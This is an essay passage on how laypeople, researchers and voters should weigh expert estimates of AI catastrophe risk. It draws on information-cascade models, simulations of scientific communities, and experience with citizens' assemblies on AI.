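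Narayanan and Kapoor would question this, since they have argued that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. A researcher who can't rule out catastrophe might write 5% because 0% sounds arrogant, and if many did so, the calculation would multiply 8 billion by a number chosen to sound modest. This is a serious worry, especially about the survey, but an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. Unreliability is a better reason to prefer precautions that would be useful at many probabilities than to treat the probability as zero.

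The argument resembles the mugging more closely when people include future generations. If a catastrophe would prevent trillions of future lives, even a one in a billion chance of it can outweigh almost anything we care about now, and the argument no longer depends on whether AI is likely to be dangerous. A layperson who is wary of this can leave future people out and see whether she reaches the same conclusion. Without them, a year's delay is still justified if the chance of catastrophe is 5%, but not if it is 0.12%.

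The objection can also be made about her own influence. Even if the risk is 5%, her letter to a politician might have a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing a catastrophe, which looks like the kind of number a mugger would use. But if a million people wrote and together lowered the risk by a tenth of a percentage point, that would be equivalent to saving 8 million lives, or eight per letter. Paying the mugger would have no such combined benefit, even if a million people did it.

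## What happens if everyone defers?

A layperson who adopts the view of researchers or forecasters will usually be right more often than if she judged the arguments herself. But deferring works only if someone else is judging the arguments. If researchers took their estimates of AI risk from one another, the survey figure she adopted could rest on the judgement of a handful of people, however many responded.

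### How a crowd settles on the wrong answer

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even if everybody reasons perfectly. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a simple model. People choose in turn between two answers that seem equally likely at the start. Each person has a private clue and can see what earlier people chose, but not their clues. Suppose each clue is right 70% of the time.

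The first person follows her clue, so the second can work out what it was. If his clue matches hers, he makes the same choice. If it doesn't, the two clues cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both chose A and the third person's clue points to B, she knows that the first clue pointed to A and that the second probably did too, so A is still about 57% likely and she chooses it. She would have chosen A whatever her clue was, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice. The fourth person and everyone after are therefore in the same position as the third. Economists call this an information cascade.

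The first two people both choose the right answer 59.5% of the time and both choose the wrong one 19.5% of the time. Otherwise they split, and the process starts again with the next two. So about 75% of cascades lead to the right answer. Someone who ignored the crowd would be right 70% of the time, so watching others adds only about five percentage points. Yet if 101 people voted using only their own clues, the majority would be wrong about once in 77,000 such votes.

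A consensus among people who defer is weak evidence, however large it is. If a thousand people in a cascade agree, the likelihood ratio is only about 3 (59.5 to 19.5), because nobody who joined after the cascade began added any information. Two people who reached the same answer independently would give a ratio of 5.4.

Giving the first person slightly better information can make the group less accurate. If she is right 71% of the time, the second person does best to copy her even when his own clue conflicts with her choice. Everyone else copies her too, so the whole group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of the ancient Hebrews, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the junior judges from following the senior ones.

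Real people don't follow the model exactly. Zollman (2025) reviews laboratory versions in *Beliefs and Social Networks* and finds that groups waste much of their information, as the theory predicts. Some people stick to their own clue when they should follow the crowd, which helps everyone behind them. But people also fail to realise that late joiners add no information, which makes cascades worse. Cascades also break easily. In one set of experiments with lines of 40 people, a cascade formed and lasted in only 8 of 116 sequences.

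AI researchers can't all be in one cascade, because their estimates of the risk vary so widely. Smaller cascades could still form inside a company or a circle of friends. Most of the AI experts in Severin Field's survey barely knew the main safety concepts, so some researchers who estimate the probability of extinction are probably repeating what they have heard. Cascades require coarse choices, such as whether to sign a letter. If people instead report exact probabilities, even someone who mostly follows the crowd can adjust her figure slightly to reflect her own evidence, and others can learn from that.

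### Why a group needs some people who hold out

In the simple model, one stubborn person makes the group more accurate. If the second person always follows his own clue instead of tossing a coin, and everyone knows this, the group's eventual accuracy rises from 75% to 81%. His own accuracy stays at 70%.

Not many people need to ignore the crowd. Peres, Rácz and colleagues proved in *How fragile are information cascades?* (2017) that a group can avoid wrong cascades if its members occasionally act on their own information alone. At the best rate, the thousandth person would be a tenth as likely to do so as the hundredth. A group of a million would then need only about twice as many independent choices as a group of a thousand.

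The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion about scientists in *The communication structure of epistemic communities* (2007), which simulates researchers who learn from their own experiments and their colleagues'. The researchers could be doctors who know that an old drug works 50% of the time, but don't know whether a new one works 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients whichever drug seems better, then updates using Bayes' rule. The doctors learn about the new drug only while somebody is prescribing it, so if it is better but an unlucky run of results leads them all to stop, they will never find out.

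When every doctor sees every result, unlucky results can put them all off the new drug at once. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, some will probably keep prescribing it for long enough to discover that it works. The less connected community is therefore right more often, but takes longer to agree. In a 2010 paper Zollman found that stubbornness has the same benefit, since doctors with strong initial opinions can share every result without giving up on the drug too soon. But when the doctors were both stubborn and poorly connected, many groups still hadn't agreed after 10,000 rounds.

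These results depend heavily on how hard the problem is. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with different numbers. With ten doctors, the advantage of sharing less shrank to under two percentage points if the new drug worked 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. With 100 doctors and the original tiny difference between the drugs, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12% of the time, compared with 100% when doctors heard only from their neighbours. But full sharing took an average of 20 rounds, compared with 1,977. Rosenstock and colleagues think it would be better to have more stubborn or exploratory researchers, or to demand more data before settling a question, than to hide good data. *Theory Choice in Epistemic Networks* (Jonard, Reijula and Marengo, 2025) likewise finds that sharing less is one of several ways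 to avoid agreeing too early, and that greater accuracy often comes with large drawbacks.

The main historical example is also doubtful. Most stomach ulcers come from a bacterium, but for decades doctors blamed acid. Zollman and others attributed this to a 1954 study by Eddy Palmer, who examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomachs because he used a stain that doesn't show them well. They argued that the study was so widely read that everyone dropped the bacterial theory together. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched the medical literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already abandoned the theory. They add that other examples of harm from too much sharing may be hard to find.

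The models still support Alexander's concession that only people without epistemic learned helplessness can discover that something basic is wrong. But in Zollman's simulations, people who hold out are useful because they keep running experiments. A layperson who is convinced by an argument about AI and repeats it produces no new evidence. The group loses much less if she defers than if a researcher does, because the researcher might have designed a test.

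### When the stance spreads too far

Some people worry that researchers are becoming too deferential. In a LessWrong discussion about the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, one person urged the institute to learn more from people who disagree with it. Another objected that people treat seeking out disagreement as a virtue in itself because epistemic learned helplessness has spread beyond the fields where it makes sense. This critic accepted the stance for subjects like ancient history, but argued that someone trying to solve a hard problem in AI safety can't get far if they keep thinking at every step that some clever person would disagree.

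The critic added that exploring disagreement has real drawbacks. A researcher in the same discussion agreed from experience, saying that people with very different basic concepts can get stuck on the preliminaries and that he often gave up without learning much. The person who had urged more contact answered that giving up because earlier conversations went badly looks more like learned helplessness than trying again does. He asked the critic to imagine two executives about to switch on an extremely powerful AI. One wants to talk to the institute first, and the other thinks that would take too long.

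Both sides have a point, because they are partly discussing different tasks. The researcher distinguished between inventing ideas, which can go faster among people who agree, and choosing between existing ones, which benefits from understanding very different views. A layperson is nearly always choosing, so the critic's argument gives her little reason to avoid the other side, but it does give specialists a reason not to copy her caution. A machine-learning researcher who answers a survey with "5%, because that's what the last survey found" is applying a policy meant for outsiders in the one field where other people need her own opinion.

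### Voters have to decide anyway

Legislators have to decide whether to make AI companies accept outside testing or slow down, and voters have to choose the legislators. Experts' estimates of the risk differ enough to support opposite policies, so legislators and voters can't just take the facts from experts and argue only about values. A legislator who suspends judgement and abstains still affects whether a law passes.

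Even if a specialist agency took over the question, elected laypeople would still have to decide what the agency may do, who runs it and how much risk is acceptable. If none of them can follow the reasons on each side, they will probably appoint whichever experts suit their party. Legislators who work through the arguments may still get the science badly wrong, as Thabo Mbeki did with HIV, but he had a consensus he could have followed. AI has no such consensus, so a legislator has to weigh reasons at least well enough to decide which specialists to trust on which question.

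Citizens' assemblies try to give ordinary people the time to assess arguments themselves. Organisers choose members partly by lottery so that the group resembles the population, then let them question witnesses, discuss the issue and make recommendations. In 2024, Belgium brought together 60 randomly selected people for three weekends to discuss AI in Europe.

The most informative example is a smaller one, a pair of citizens' juries that Sabine van der Veer and colleagues ran in Britain, each with 18 people who met for five days. The jurors chose between AI systems that were more accurate and ones that could better explain their decisions. They considered two medical uses, such as diagnosing strokes, and two others, such as screening job applicants. They preferred accuracy for the medical uses but valued explanations at least as much for the others, partly because an explanation can help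 people spot bias or do better next time. The jurors drew these sensible distinctions without being specialists.

But the researchers told the jurors how accurate each system was, so the jury only had to decide what mattered more. In the dispute over AI catastrophe, people disagree about the facts too. The People's Panel on AI came closer to that subject in 2023, when 11 members of the public followed events held around the British government's AI safety summit. Their recommendations included a global body to govern AI. That may be a good idea, but there is no known correct answer to compare it with, so we can't tell from the panel whether its members could distinguish sound arguments from unsound ones.

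Assemblies also depend on whoever picks the witnesses. Organisers could test this by running several assemblies on the same question, each with a different balance of worried and sceptical specialists. If the recommendations followed that balance, the members would be deferring to the organisers' choice without knowing it. Cascades can also start within an assembly, when the first confident speaker sways the other members. Members could reduce that risk by writing down their views before anyone speaks.

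### Keeping two numbers

One possible compromise is for a person to form and record her own impression of an argument, but act on a view that also takes account of what other people think. Forecasters sometimes call the first an independent impression and the second an all-things-considered belief. A reader might write, "The argument alone makes me think 30%, but given what specialists say, I believe 6%." She would use 6% when deciding how to vote and report both figures if a pollster asked.

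Publishing private clues works extremely well in the cascade model. The table shows how often people at different places in the line choose correctly when everyone publishes their clue but still chooses whichever answer is more likely given all they know.

| Place in line | Sees only earlier choices | Sees earlier clues too |
|---|---|---|
| 3rd | 74% | 78% |
| 5th | 75% | 84% |
| 11th | 75% | 92% |
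| 101st | 75% | 99.999% |

People can help the group without acting on a poor private judgement. Those who come early can publish their clues, which does them no harm and helps those who come later a great deal.

When Alexander tells a theorist that an argument makes complete sense and then refuses to change his mind, he is already reporting his impression of the argument while acting on something else. He only needs to make clear which is which. If he refuses to hear the argument, however, he has no impression to report.

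The table makes the compromise look better than it would be for laypeople, because it assumes that people's mistakes are independent. If 1,001 laypeople were each right 55% of the time and made independent mistakes, their majority would be right 99.9% of the time, far more often than a specialist who is right 70% of the time. But laypeople may read the same popular books. If those books helped on 60% of questions, making each reader right 65% of the time, and misled on the other 40%, making each reader right only 40% of the time, readers would still be right 55% of the time on average. Their majority, however, would be right on only about 60% of questions, and adding more readers of the same books would hardly improve that.

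The most useful impressions to record are therefore those of people with different evidence, such as security engineers, economists and employees who have worked with unreleased models. A layperson's impression is worth recording mainly if she forms it before looking up what everyone else thinks, and notes what she read. Later readers could then tell if 500 worried people had all watched the same video.

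The compromise is harder to apply in elections, because voters can give only one answer. If everybody votes according to the pooled view, a landslide may reflect the opinions of a few specialists, and a politician who cites it as independent support for those specialists would be counting their opinions twice. Surveys can avoid this by asking people for both their own estimate and the one they reach after deferring, and publishing the two separately.
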